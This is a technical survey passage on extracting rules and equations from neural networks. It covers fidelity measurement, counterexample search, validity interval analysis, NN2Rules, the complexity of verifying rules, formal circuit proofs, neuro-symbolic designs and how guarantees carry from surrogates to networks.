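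In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, Alford, Gu and colleagues, including Cranmer (2026), predicted how long a system of three planets lasts before two of them come dangerously close. They trained a network on 113,543 simulated systems at or near resonance, where the planets' orbital periods are close to simple ratios such as 2:3. They then used symbolic regression to imitate its predictions. The "random" systems in the table started from random arrangements, and the "grid" systems had circular orbits in a single plane, with evenly varied period ratios.

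| Test systems | Network | Equations from the network | Equations fitted directly to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonant, as in training | 1.12, 87% | 1.34, 81% | 1.22, 78% |
| Random | 1.26, 84% | 1.42, 72% | 1.34, 62% |
| Grid | 1.74, 73% | 1.52, 60% | 1.57, 80% |

The first number in each cell is the error in predicted lifetime for unstable systems, in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of about ten. The second is the accuracy at predicting whether a system survives for a billion orbits.

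The extracted equations beat the network at predicting lifetimes in the grid, as in the 2020 experiment. But they were worse at telling stable grid systems from unstable ones, because they labelled 54% of the stable systems as unstable, compared with 33% for the network. On random systems, they were worse than the network by both measures. The results only partly support Alford and colleagues' claim that distilling a network works better than fitting equations directly, since the directly fitted equations had lower lifetime errors on two of the three test sets and the highest accuracy on the grid. Their other evidence comes from five-planet systems, where the extracted equations reproduced the sharp drops in lifetime near resonances and the directly fitted ones extrapolated less well, but the extracted equations were biased when the planets were close together.

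A model written as a formula doesn't necessarily extrapolate. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) distinguishes methods that find the true formula from methods that merely fit the data. The true formula is correct on any input, so the search program PySR, which often found it, lost very little accuracy outside the training range. Transformers trained to output formulas lost much more, much as polynomial curves do. *Neural Symbolic Regression of Complex Network Dynamics* (2024) reports that formulas for the spread of an infection, including some with the correct basic structure, had low errors within the range of the data and much higher errors beyond it. Both studies fitted formulas to data, not to a network, but an equation extracted from a network can presumably overfit the network's outputs in the same way.

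### Broader sampling and counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to query the network on a wider range of inputs. Suppose half of the queries to the 2-of-{a, b, c} unit come from the original data, where c equals a, and half are drawn uniformly from all eight combinations. The rule "a" now disagrees with the unit on 12.5% of queries, so the method can detect the problem. The second bound also applies, because every combination can now appear. Inputs where c is the opposite of a are four times as common in the new population as in the queries, so the disagreement there is at most 4 × 12.5% = 50%, which matches the actual rate. A surrogate that agreed with the unit on 99% of such queries would be guaranteed to agree with it on at least 96% of inputs in that population.

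Broader queries help only if the surrogate is large enough to represent the behavior they reveal. A surrogate limited to one condition can't express 2-of-{a, b, c}, regardless of the queries. Broader queries can also lower fidelity on ordinary inputs, as they did on the telephone-fault task when TREPAN sampled features independently.

Searching for counterexamples uses queries more efficiently. For each of the four familiar inputs to the unit, changing one value can make the rule and the unit disagree. For example, with a and c true and b false, switching c off turns the unit off, but the rule still gives "on". A search that changes one value at a time would find a counterexample almost immediately. The method can add it to the training examples, fit the rules again and repeat the search.

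Weiss and colleagues' guided search on recurrent networks found a wrongly accepted string that random sampling had missed. But a search that finds no counterexample may still have missed one, unless it covers every input.

A counterexample may also be irrelevant, for instance if a and c record the same fact and so never differ in real inputs. The method can't determine this from the network, so someone who knows the data has to decide which combinations could occur.

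### Robust training and stated limits

A surrogate can also be trained to minimize its disagreement with the network on the worst distribution in a chosen set, rather than on the data alone. Whether this helps depends on the set. Suppose the set contains every distribution that makes no input more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The worst of these puts as much weight as possible on the inputs where the surrogate and network disagree, which multiplies the disagreement by C, up to a maximum of 100%. The surrogate with the lowest disagreement on the data therefore also has the lowest worst-case disagreement, so training for the worst case gains nothing.

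It can help when the possible changes are more specific. Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants come from branch 1 and 10% from branch 2, and the bank can choose between two rule sets:

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set A | 98% | 70% | 95.2% |
| Rule set B | 94% | 92% | 93.8% |

Ordinary training selects A, while training for the worst branch selects B, which is safer if branch 2's share is about to grow. Training for the worst branch protects only against changes in the mix of branches, not against a new kind of applicant. Friedman and colleagues expect their clusters would be more faithful if the underlying data included deeper nesting, but they did not test this. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests changing the model itself by combining symbolic parts with large networks.

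The remaining option is to state where the surrogate applies and use it only there. Shao and colleagues measured how much this can help. The halo catalogues they trained on contained between about 1,000 and 6,000 objects, but some galaxy catalogues contained fewer than 500. The table shows the equations' average error with and without the galaxy catalogues outside the training range.

| Simulations | All catalogues | 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies |
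|---|---|---|
| ASTRID | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SB28 | 16.17% | 12.24% |
| SIMBA | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The limit reduced errors most where they were largest and made almost no difference elsewhere. These errors are measured against the true value, so they reflect the equations' accuracy rather than their agreement with the network. But in the three groups with the biggest gains, a large share of the catalogues fell outside the limit and got no answer.

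Checking the range of each input separately can miss unfamiliar combinations. In the example with the unit, a, b and c each take both values in the original data, so every unfamiliar combination would pass. The rule's limit has to describe the combination, as in "on if a, provided that c equals a". With that condition, the rule is correct wherever it applies, but it covers only half of the inputs when all eight combinations are equally common, and none when c is always the opposite of a.

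If the network is still running, its owner can also measure fidelity on new inputs as they arrive, because comparing the rules' output with the network's doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The earlier limit of roughly 3/n applies to these inputs too, as long as their distribution doesn't change again.

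## Proving that rules match the network

Exact extraction comes with a proof that the surrogate and the network agree on every input in a stated domain. Fidelity is therefore 100% for every distribution over that domain. Testing on a sample can't guarantee this, because the two may disagree on inputs outside the sample, and those inputs may be more common under a different distribution.

A claim that a rule matches a network must specify which inputs it covers. The rule 2-of-{a, b, c} agrees with the earlier threshold unit on all 16 combinations of yes/no inputs, so its fidelity on such inputs is 100% however often each combination occurs. The match can fail if inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and the rule counts values above 0.5 as true. With a and b at 0.6 and the other inputs at 0, the rule gives "on", but the unit stays off because its weighted sum is 2.4, below its threshold of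 3.5.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, introduced a way to test a rule on all its inputs at once. Validity interval analysis passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. On the threshold unit, whose weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, it works like this:

- **"On if a and b."** Set a and b to 1 and let c and d range from 0 to 1. The sum is then between 4.0 and 6.1. The whole range is above 3.5, which proves the rule.
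- **"On if a."** Set only a to 1. The sum is now between 2.1 and 6.1, so the proof fails. The lowest value occurs when b, c and d are all false, and this input is a counterexample that refutes the rule.

The analysis can also run backward, from a condition on the output to conditions on the inputs. Suppose a is true and the unit is off. Then 1.9b + 2.0c + 0.1d can be at most 1.4, so b is at most 0.74 and c at most 0.70. For yes/no inputs, both must be false. If a and b are both true and the unit is off, 2.0c + 0.1d must be at most −0.5, which is impossible, so this also proves the first rule. According to the summary in *NN2Rules*, Thrun's method finds these limits by linear programming and alternates between forward and backward passes.

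Ranges also avoid the rounding error that appeared earlier when this unit's sigmoid output fed a second unit with a weight of 4 and a threshold of 3. When a and b are true, the first unit's output is between 0.62 and 0.93, so the second unit receives between 2.49 and 3.72. That range includes the threshold, so the analysis correctly does not prove "on if a and b". When a, b and c are all true, the second unit receives at least 3.69, which is above the threshold and proves the correct rule, "on if a, b and c".

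Any rule that interval analysis proves is true, but the method can fail to prove some true rules because it tracks only the range of each unit's output. Suppose two hidden units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Interval analysis doesn't track the fact that the two outputs are equal, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference and can't prove that the difference stays below 0.5. Splitting the range of x into four equal parts and analyzing each separately lowers the computed upper bound to 0.25, which is enough to prove the rule. But splitting each of ten inputs into four parts would create about a million cases.

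### Exact extraction with NN2Rules

Validity interval analysis checks a rule that someone has already proposed. *NN2Rules* instead generates a complete list of rules from the weights, so the list matches the network by construction.

The method relies on ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once it is known which units are active (have a positive sum), the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic. *NN2Rules* finds the input conditions for each pattern of active units:

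1. For each unit in the first layer, find the combinations of feature values that guarantee a positive sum, and those that guarantee the opposite. The unit's output is its weighted sum in the first case and 0 in the second.
2. For each unit in the next layer, combine the conditions of the units that feed it. Within each combination, every incoming value is a known linear formula, so the unit's own sum is also a linear formula in the original inputs.
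3. Split each combination according to the sign of this sum, as in step 1, and continue to the output.
4. Keep the conditions under which the output unit's sum is positive. These are the rules for "yes".

The paper illustrates this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). With each feature value coded as 1 or 0, the two hidden units are

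n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is positive.

| Tomato | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| Red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |

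The extracted rules are "ripe if red and medium" and "ripe if red and big". Fidelity is 100% because the conditions cover every possible tomato and each step only rewrites the network's arithmetic. The argument holds only for ReLU hidden units, because the method approximates sigmoid units as on/off switches. The features must also be categorical, so a numerical feature such as age has to be divided into bins before training.

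The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The shortened lists in the table keep only the rules that at least one training example satisfies.

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened | Fidelity, shortened | Fidelity where the network is wrong, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
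| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Shortening the income list removes 96% of its rules with little loss of fidelity. On the nursery task, dropping just 38 rules hardly affects overall fidelity, but the shortened list fails to reproduce nearly half of the network's test errors. The dropped rules describe combinations of inputs that never appeared in training, where a network is especially likely to be wrong. A tree fitted to the network's outputs on the training data reproduced 87.5% of those errors.

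A list of 12,802 rules is too long for anyone to read, and much longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct "yes" cases in the income data. It is long partly because *NN2Rules* requires every rule to specify the features in a fixed order, which lets it combine conditions quickly. A condition on the ninth feature alone would need 54,432 separate rules for the income data, one for each combination of the first eight features.

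These domains are also small enough to run the network on every possible input, so anyone could measure the exact fidelity of any surrogate, including a short decision tree, without a special extraction method. Exact extraction would be more valuable where there are too many inputs to test, but there the number of linear regions becomes a problem. The nine hidden units in these experiments have at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns of activity, whereas 100 units have about 10³⁰. Many patterns can't occur, but a single layer of 100 units with ten numerical inputs can still divide the input space into about 19 trillion regions. Neighbouring regions often get the same class and could share a rule, but a method that works region by region has to visit them before it can merge them.

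### The complexity of checking a rule

Checking even one proposed rule is hard in the worst case. A rule has the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", and it holds only if this is true for every input. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

A yes/no problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here "no" means that the rule fails. Wurm's certificate is the list of units that are active on a counterexample, rather than the counterexample itself. Given this list, the network and the rule become a system of linear constraints, and linear programming can quickly find an input that satisfies them. Each pattern of active units is therefore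 easy to check, and the difficulty comes from the number of patterns.

"Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Wurm shows this with 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Wurm converts any such formula into a network, using a function f that ReLU units can compute. The function f leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1.

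1. Each variable x becomes an input between 0 and 1, with two units: f(2x − 1) for "x" and f(1 − 2x) for "not x". At least one of them is always 0.
2. Each clause becomes a unit that applies f to the sum of its three terms. Its output is positive only if at least one term is positive, and it is never more than 1.
3. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause units − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause unit outputs 1.

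The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For the formula "(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)", setting x to 1 and the others to 0 is a satisfying assignment. Both clause units then output 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule fails. Allowing fractional inputs doesn't change this, because rounding an input that produces an output of 1 also gives a satisfying assignment. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, so a fast method for checking every rule would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

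The result also covers m-of-n rules and rules that compare weighted sums. Wurm separately proves that no finite set of rules of this kind can completely determine the function of a network with numerical outputs unless that function is constant, because several functions can satisfy a rule that gives a range for the output. This is one reason to extract rules for a class, as *NN2Rules* does, rather than for a probability. Wurm reports knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had proposed a method for it three decades before.

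Checking a particular network can be quick even though the problem is co-NP-complete. Co-NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network (if P ≠ NP, as is usually believed), but trained networks are not built to encode 3SAT problems. Within a rule's domain, many units may be active for every input or for none. If interval analysis shows this for 90 of 100 units, at most 1,024 activation patterns remain to be checked. Vidal and Ferry make the same point about hard optimisation problems in general. They report that solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with discrete choices, have become between 1,000 and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

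### Checking two models against each other

A solver can compare a whole surrogate with a network by treating them as one system with shared inputs and searching for an input on which their outputs differ. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. For a decision tree, the solver can check each leaf separately, searching for an input that reaches the leaf but gets a different class from the network. If no such input exists for any leaf, the tree matches the network on the whole domain.

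Much of the research on equivalence compares two neural networks, such as an original and a smaller version with some weights removed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two definitions. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their numerical outputs never differ by ε or more, and Top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. Earlier work had shown that checking ε-equivalence is co-NP-complete, and the paper proves the same for Top-1 equivalence.

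Their method tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2.00x in one network and 2.01x in the other, with x between 0 and 1. Bounding each unit separately gives ranges of 0 to 2.00 and 0 to 2.01, which allow a difference of up to 2.01. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, their tool had a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The technique didn't help with Top-1 equivalence, which they attribute to a basic limitation of working with differences. A rule list has no layers to match with the network's, so the method can't be directly applied to checking extracted rules.

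### Compact proofs for a small transformer

A proof can establish something weaker than perfect agreement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy, using an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proofs.

The experiment used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A model's accuracy is the fraction of all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences that it gets right. Since the correct answer is always the largest number, this accuracy is also the fidelity of the rule "output the largest number" to the model, so a proof of 95% accuracy is also a proof of 95% fidelity.

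The models appear to work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A short proof could use this explanation in place of the weights if the explanation were perfect. Because it leaves out parts of the model, the proof must assume that those parts always have the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
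|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's internal paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on the unexplained parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and derives the other cases from those. The later proofs are even shorter, but their bounds are far below the models' actual accuracy.

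Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds for a given length of proof. This makes sense, since a more faithful explanation leaves less for the proof to cover with worst-case assumptions. The main obstacle is that small unexplained parts add up. If 64 leftover terms are each +0.1 or −0.1 at random, their sum is typically about 0.8 in size. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 6.4, which may be enough to reverse an answer. Larger models have more such terms and more layers through which they can grow.

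### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually check a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a task, by comparing its outputs with the whole network's on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the two agree throughout a small continuous region around each input.

The method starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. After each removal, it uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the output scores of the remaining circuit and the full network could differ by more than a chosen tolerance on the same input anywhere in the region. If the verifier proves that they can't, the component stays out.

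They tested this on image networks from an annual verification competition and similar benchmarks. The components were single units for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (camera images for guiding aircraft on the ground). The fourth column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

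| Dataset | Components, sampling | Components, proof | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, proof | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 180 s |

On average, the proved circuits contain only one to three more components than the sampled ones, so most of the sampled circuits were close to robust but lacked components that mattered for nearby inputs. Proving takes longer than sampling, which took less than a second.

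These circuits replace the missing components' outputs with zeros, which is an arbitrary choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also searched for circuits that stay faithful for any values those components could produce from inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with the usual fixed replacements passed this test.

A circuit can look minimal when it is not. Suppose a network's output is x₂, and a circuit takes the exclusive or of three components, x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit's output is correct. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves x₂, which is still correct. A method that tries removing only one component at a time would therefore keep both copies.

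A circuit is still a piece of neural network, so these proofs don't say what rule it follows. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, goes a step further and compares circuits with symbolic programs. One task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation, and another is to choose the right kind of closing bracket. The program simply copies the opener's type. Somani checks four properties:

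- The circuit makes the same choice as the program on every input in the domain.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit matters for at least one input.
- Small changes to the circuit's final internal vector don't change the choice.

In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task, the circuits for the quotes task (three connections) and the brackets task (six connections) had all four properties. With so few inputs, running them all is enough to prove the first property. A solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

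Scaling up to a model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. To make proofs easier, Somani simplified the model's attention and activation functions and removed its layer normalization, which had also blocked some of the transformer decompilations described earlier. Somani then searched for circuits by pruning and tested each one on new prompts. A bracket circuit that was perfect on the 256 prompts used to select it got 247 of 256 new ones right. A circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256. A bracket circuit selected on 768 prompts got all 512 new ones right, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512.

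Pruning hadn't produced a small circuit that was always right, so Somani replaced the quote circuit's two attention heads with short programs and retrained only the weights attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three connections and uses one of the two programs. It passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The proof compares only the scores of the two quotation marks and applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. A solver also found a counterexample outside the listed prompts.

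Even within those prompts, the proof shows that the circuit follows the rule, but not that the model depends on the circuit. When Somani disabled the two attention heads that programs had replaced, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original network already had another way to reach the answer.

A separate experiment tested a program that agreed with a quote circuit on all the examples used to select it. The solver refuted the program with the three-symbol input `!"!`, for which the circuit output a single quotation mark and the program output a double one.

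### When the proof is about a stand-in

If a model is simplified to make a proof possible, the proof may not cover the original model. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) gives an example, using networks that imitate slow simulations of how a substance spreads, drifts and decays. One property to prove has the same form as an extracted rule: if every starting concentration is at least 0.1, no predicted concentration is negative. The domain is all sufficiently smooth starting conditions with values up to 5.

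Baheri and Laguna Peralta first translated ten very small networks, with 85 to 117 parameters, exactly into constraints for the Z3 solver. Z3 proved the property for two of the six networks without ReLU units and found counterexamples for the other four. It found a counterexample for one of the four networks with ReLU units and ran out of time on the other three. Even the smallest of these has 16 ReLU units, which can be active or inactive in up to 65,536 combinations. They expect specialised verifiers to do better than Z3.

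They then tried a simpler translation on eight networks with up to 3,249 parameters. Part of each network splits its input into waves of different frequencies, rescales them and transforms them back. The simpler translation computes this part's output for one reference input and reuses it for all others. Z3 proved the property for all eight networks, in at most 2.2 seconds each, but the proofs hold only for these simplified versions, not for the original networks.

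A proof about a network with a frozen part may not hold for the original network. Suppose a network computes 1 + x − 2x, where x is between 0 and 2, and we freeze the −2x term at its value for a reference input of 0.5, which is −1. The frozen version computes 1 + x − 1 = x, so a proof that its output is never negative is correct. But the original network computes 1 − x, which is −0.5 when x is 1.5.

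Counterexamples from a stand-in are safer to use than proofs, because anyone can check them by running the original network. For a second property, that the total amount of the substance doesn't increase, Z3 found counterexamples for four of the frozen versions. Three of the four were also counterexamples for the original networks. Extending a proof to the original is harder, because it requires a second proof that limits how much the stand-in and the original can differ anywhere in the domain. The researchers derived such a bound for the distilled drone policies, but it was too loose to be useful.

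## Extracted rules compared with systems built symbolic from the start

A system built symbolic from the start uses explicit rules or programs to make its decisions, so nobody needs to extract rules that approximate it later. Most of these systems still use a neural network to turn raw inputs, such as camera images, into the facts that the rules use. Their guarantees depend on which parts the rules cover.

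### What built-symbolic systems guarantee

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design with two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, estimates how likely each concept is to be present in the input. An inference layer then applies fixed rules to the concepts to produce a label. In the paper's driving example, the concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rule is to stop if and only if at least one of them is present. The training images are usually labelled with only the correct action, because labelling every concept is expensive.

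DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, combines neural networks with probabilistic logic in this way. It finds the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every combination c for which the rules give y.

Suppose the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.4 each, independently. The probability that neither is present is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so "stop" gets 0.64 and the car stops. Any combination of concepts and label that breaks the rules gets zero probability, even on unfamiliar inputs. This guarantee assumes that the rules are correct, and it applies only to the concepts the network predicts, which may differ from what is on the road.

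The same example shows that two systems can follow the same rule and act differently. "Neither" is the most likely single combination, with a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 for the other three. Logic Tensor Networks, a related design, pick the most likely combination before choosing a label, so a car using them would keep going. An explanation that listed only the most likely concepts would contradict DeepProbLog's decision to stop.

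Other designs apply the rules at different points:

- **During training only.** The "semantic loss" penalises a network for outputs that break the rules. After training, the network runs without the rules, so nothing guarantees that it follows them on new inputs.
- **At the output.** A semantic probabilistic layer, a design from 2022, gives forbidden outputs zero probability and rescales the rest. Suppose a network gives "stop" and "move forward" a probability of 0.6 each, independently, and the rule forbids choosing both. Removing that combination leaves probabilities of 0.375 for each action alone and 0.25 for neither. Because this rule mentions only outputs, its guarantee doesn't depend on learned concepts.
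- **Throughout the network.** Transformer Programs, a design from 2023, restrict a transformer during training so that its finished form converts directly into a readable program. The program computes the same function as the finished model. By comparison, Huang and colleagues can start from an ordinary trained transformer, but their short programs only approximate it.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

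In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains networks whose units correspond to operations in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. In this logic, "a AND b" is max(0, a + b − 1), "a OR b" is min(1, a + b), and "NOT a" is 1 − a. A unit that adds two inputs and a bias of −1, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, computes "a AND b". With a bias of 0, it computes "a OR b". Both are exact for all inputs between 0 and 1, including those where a rule extracted for yes/no inputs would fail.

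Each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, and the bias must also fit the pattern for AND or OR. A unit with three inputs of weight 1 needs a bias of −2 for AND or 0 for OR. With a bias of −1, it computes 2-of-3 on yes/no inputs, which is neither AND nor OR. Leandro's method then looks for the closest formula made from two-input operations. The candidates are "(a OR b) AND c" and "(a AND b) OR c", up to reordering, and each is wrong on one of the eight input combinations. So m-of-n rules, which suit ordinary units well, are awkward to read from these networks.

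Some deeper networks have shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Leandro also proves that the unit joining the two paths always computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0. The proof doesn't cover the layer that the shortcut bypasses, so one of the inputs to the AND or OR may still be unreadable.

The experiments compare three ways of pushing weights to whole numbers, with ten runs of each on six data sets. According to Leandro, only one formula needed no approximation. It came from the third of the artificial MONKS problems, which describe robots, and it accepts a robot unless it has a certain body shape or jacket colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, but the ten runs of the method that produced it averaged 71.4%.

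Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to noisy labels. The formula is more likely missing part of the rule, because in the standard version of this problem only the training labels contain noise. The correct rule also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape. The formula rejects the 12 of these with octagonal bodies, and 12 out of 432 is 2.8%. A formula that describes a network exactly can therefore still leave out part of the correct rule.

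Accuracy was low elsewhere. On heart disease, the three methods averaged between 57.0% and 60.7%. TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% on heart-disease data in 1995, although the tests aren't directly comparable. Leandro highlights a five-feature formula with 85.0% accuracy, but the method that produced it scored 60.0% in all ten tabulated runs, so the formula must come from a different run.

### Carrying a guarantee from rules to a network

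Someone who proves that extracted rules meet a requirement may want to conclude that the network meets it too. Suppose the requirement is "never approve an applicant under 18", which can be checked from a single input and its output. Let V(s) and V(f) be the shares of inputs on which the extracted rules (the surrogate, s) and the network (f) break the requirement, and let d be the share on which their outputs differ.

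Whenever the network breaks the requirement, either the surrogate gives the same output and breaks it too, or the two disagree. Therefore

V(f) ≤ V(s) + d.

If the rules never break the requirement and their fidelity is 97.9%, the network could still break it on 2.1% of inputs, or 21,000 out of a million applicants. These rates must all refer to the same input distribution, because the rules and the network can disagree more often when the inputs change.

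Some requirements compare two inputs, such as "changing the applicant's gender must not change the answer". The network can break this requirement only if the surrogate does or if the two models disagree on either version of the applicant. If both versions follow the distribution used to measure fidelity, the bound becomes V(s) + 2d.

This argument is most useful when someone has proved a limit on d. With exact extraction, d is zero and the whole guarantee carries over. When d is only an estimate from a test, checking the network directly is usually better. Suppose a test of 3,000 inputs finds 63 disagreements and no violations by either model. The estimate of d alone is 2.1%, while the absence of violations limits the network's violation rate to at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

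### The drone calculation

The bound is much weaker when a model makes many decisions in a row. Imagine running a tree and a network from the same starting state in a world without randomness. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the network can have a collision that the tree avoids only in an episode with at least one disagreement. If they disagree on a share ε of the states the network visits, the chance of this over H steps is at most Hε:

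P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + Hε.

The earlier bound for imitation learning has an extra factor of T because a wrong action can add to the cost at every later step, whereas this bound counts each episode at most once.

For the distilled drone policies, ε is 2.1% and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. The added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, so the bound is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal report this figure, but it is too low because their fidelity score covers one drone's decisions at a time. With five drones, any of which could deviate from its tree, the added term is 5 × 4.2 = 21.

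The trees' calculated collision probability is 0.3% and the limit is 1%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements between the trees and the network. Dividing by 200 steps and five drones gives a permitted disagreement rate of 0.0007% per decision. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 430,000 independent decisions with no disagreements. The held-out set contained 20,000 decisions, and at 97.9% fidelity the trees disagreed with the network on about 420 of them.

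The safety claim for the networks therefore rests on the 10,000 simulated episodes, which ran the networks themselves and did not depend on the extracted trees.

### Explaining, replacing or overruling the network

An organisation with a network and a set of extracted rules can make decisions with the network and use the rules to explain them, or it can make decisions with the rules. Running both and using the rules' answer wherever the two differ gives the same decisions as using the rules alone, because the output is the rules' answer in every case. Running the network then only adds computation.

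The network matters if a person handles the cases where it and the extracted tree disagree. The table uses TREPAN's results on promoter sequences, where the network and the tree were both right on 81.95% of them and both wrong on 3.75%.

| Arrangement | Does a proof about the rules cover the decisions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network decides, rules explain | Only up to the disagreement rate | 90.6% |
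| Rules decide | Yes | 87.6% |
| Rules overrule the network | Yes | 87.6% |
| A person decides when they disagree | Yes, for automatic decisions | 95.6% on the 85.7% decided automatically |

In the last arrangement, every automatic decision matches the rules' output, so a requirement proved for the rules also holds for those decisions, whatever the fidelity. Low fidelity means more work for staff, who have to decide 14.3% of the cases.

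A shield replaces the network's action only when that action would break a stated constraint. The network can still outperform any readable rule set, but the shield guarantees only that the constraint is met, and it needs a permitted action to fall back on.

Extracted rules that replace a network can be verified in the same way as rules that a person wrote or a program learned from data. For example, a proof that a rule set never approves anyone under 18 depends only on the rules, so it holds however the rules were produced.

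The performance lost by replacing a network with extracted rules varies widely. Among the control policies described earlier, one tree matched the perfect Pong score, while another earned 44% less reward than its network on HalfCheetah.

It is unclear how much performance the drones lose by using the trees, because the trees' 43.8% success rate at finding all three targets was calculated by the model checker, not measured in flight. Farooq and Iqbal also report that the tree model captures at least three targets in at least 70% of episodes. With three targets and the same 200-step limit, both figures should describe the same event, but they don't explain the difference.

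### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument against using surrogates as explanations. Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings such as bail and medicine, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

Part of the argument is that an explanation with perfect fidelity to the original model could replace the model, and one with imperfect fidelity is wrong for some cases. With 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones can't rely on any of them.

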